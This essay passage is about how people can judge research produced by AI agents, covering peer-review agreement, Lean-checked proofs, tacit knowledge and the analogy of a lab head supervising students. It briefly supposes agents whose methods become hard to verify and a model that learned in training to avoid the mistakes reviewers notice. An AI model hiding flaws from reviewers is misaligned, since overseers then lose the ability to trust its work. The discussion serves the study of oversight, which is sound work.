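
If the two committees had chosen at random, they would have agreed on accepting only about six papers, so the reviewers did share some standards. In this example, a paper that the first committee accepted has a one in two chance of being accepted by the second, while a paper it rejected has a chance of about one in six. Rejections are therefore easier to reproduce than acceptances, which gives some support to the verdicts in Kirgis and colleagues' study.

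These committees judged papers in a familiar format, in a field with many experts. Two laboratories judging a new theory of scheming might agree less. A laboratory could measure agreement by having two groups assess the same work separately, though agreement would not prove them right.

Automated reviewers do not yet solve the problem. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) used a measure called SAR to score 39 papers that Claude Code had produced and 200 human submissions to ICLR, an AI conference. The AI papers averaged 5.45, between rejected human papers at 5.34 and accepted ones at 5.59. But the averages for accepted and rejected papers differ by only a quarter of a point, while the AI papers' scores had a standard deviation of 0.70, so the measure is little help in judging whether a particular paper deserves acceptance.

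### Mathematics with machine-checked proofs

Mathematicians can settle whether a result is correct more firmly than other researchers can, so their field shows what remains to be judged once correctness is settled. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

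A reader who trusts Lean doesn't have to check the steps of a proof, but somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims. For example, no number equals itself minus one, but Lean defines zero minus one as zero for the natural numbers, so a careless translation of this statement would be false. An expert can usually find such a mismatch much faster than she could check a long proof.

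Checking a proof in Lean also doesn't show whether the theorem is important. If an expert needed a week to understand each manuscript and judge its contribution, 722 manuscripts would take that expert about 15 years of full-time work. Mathematicians could start with the results that answer well-known questions, but they might then overlook a new idea in an obscure result.

Mathematicians disagreed about the value of computer proofs long before language models existed. In 1976 Appel and Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough for any map. In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston wrote that the controversy over their proof reflected mathematicians' continuing desire to understand why the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about it.

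Machine checking can sometimes help people judge new ideas. In 2020 Peter Scholze asked others to check one of his theorems in Lean because he was not completely sure of the proof. They confirmed the most difficult part within about six months, and Scholze said the work had helped him see what made the argument succeed. But people did that work and discussed it with him. If a model writes both the proof and its Lean version, mathematicians can know that the theorem is true without anyone learning why.

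*How to be a scientist in the age of AI* (Mol, 2026) argues that even if computers produce all the answers, society will want people who understand the important ones and choose important questions. People need to trust results, explain them to one another and apply them. Mol worries about a society in which hardly anyone could verify what a small educated elite with powerful computers told them.

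Alignment researchers could face this problem without a tool as reliable as Lean. Anthropic warns of an "alien science" whose ideas people can no longer verify. This has not happened yet. Wen and colleagues say they spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' methods than inventing them would have taken. They expect methods to become harder to understand and check if developers reward agents only for results, and they suggest also training agents to make their work understandable.

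Chen and colleagues similarly required an agent to write a short paper before each experiment, explaining its method and the reasons for it. The agent could not change the paper after seeing the result, and a second AI system checked that the paper matched the code. A person who only wants to improve a benchmark may not need to read such papers, but someone who has to decide whether a method will work on a more capable model needs to know why it worked on this one.

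### Whether judging requires doing

If good judgement depends on continuing to do research by hand, delegation will erode it. Bisht and colleagues provide part of the case for this by citing the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who argued that people know things they can't fully put into words. An experienced researcher may notice that a curve has the wrong shape without being able to say exactly why. If such knowledge comes from practice, someone who only reads agents' reports may never acquire it.

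But people can write down some of what practice teaches. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a newborn was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it. At first the nurses couldn't explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the signs they had used, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. The researchers then used these signs to train new nurses.

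Records of failure can also replace some experience. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine learning model trained on unpublished failed chemical experiments predicted more accurately than experienced chemists how to make new compounds. Research agents can record every failed attempt, which would give newcomers far more past mistakes to practise on than one person could collect.

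Heads of laboratories are the most obvious evidence against the claim that people must keep doing research to judge it well. A professor may supervise twenty people and not have run an experiment for fifteen years, but she still decides which projects to start, which results to doubt and which papers to submit. Many laboratories work this way, but that does not prove that they work well. A better test would be to ask heads who still do experiments and heads who don't to predict the same unpublished results.

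Even if the two groups did equally well, the result would show only that people can keep their judgement after they stop doing the work. Most heads of laboratories first spent years at the bench, so their example is weak evidence that newcomers who have delegated from the start can develop the same judgement.

Professors also keep practising their judgement. A professor says in a meeting that a result looks wrong, and two weeks later a student tells her whether she was right. Kahneman and Klein's second condition requires this kind of feedback, and people can get it without doing every experiment themselves. A researcher who predicts the outcome before opening an agent's report, and later learns whether the result held up, may preserve more judgement than one who occasionally writes code by hand. This is plausible, but neither Chen and colleagues nor Kirgis and colleagues tested it.

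### The professor and the pilot

The head of a laboratory is a better comparison than the pilot for much of this work. She judges unfamiliar results, usually has time to think, and doesn't wait for an alarm before getting involved. But her ability to supervise work she no longer does depends partly on advantages that a researcher supervising agents may lack.

Her students make mistakes she recognizes. She probably contaminated a sample or misread a control herself when she was young, so she knows what to ask. An agent may make mistakes that no student would, or may have learned during training to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice. In either case, her experience would help less.

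Students also produce work slowly. If ten students each write two papers a year, the professor has more than two weeks for each paper. In Chen and colleagues' study, five agents produced about 150 scored methods in at most 48 hours, or roughly one every 19 minutes. Nobody could discuss all of these in a weekly meeting. The researchers could use the scores to ignore most of them, but work that needs judgement has no such filter.

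Experienced supervisors can miss serious problems even when the work comes from a person. In 2001 the physicist Jan Hendrik Schön of Bell Labs published, on average, a paper every eight days. Other scientists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments contained identical noise. In 2002 investigators found misconduct in 16 of the 24 cases they examined. They cleared his co-authors of misconduct but questioned whether the senior physicist Bertram Batlogg had been critical enough.

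A professor also learns over several years which students to trust with which tasks, by seeing whether their results hold up and whether they admit mistakes. Anthropic moved from Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 between February and May 2026, less time than many students need to finish a first project. Experience with one model may be of little use in judging the next, even when the name barely changes.

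A laboratory can partly compensate by giving a new model hundreds of tasks with known answers, but it would learn least about the model's work on problems without known answers, where a professor relies most on trust. The professor also has experienced staff who still do experiments and can tell her when a method she remembers no longer works. If a laboratory replaces most such staff with agents, its senior researchers will have to judge the agents' work without that help.
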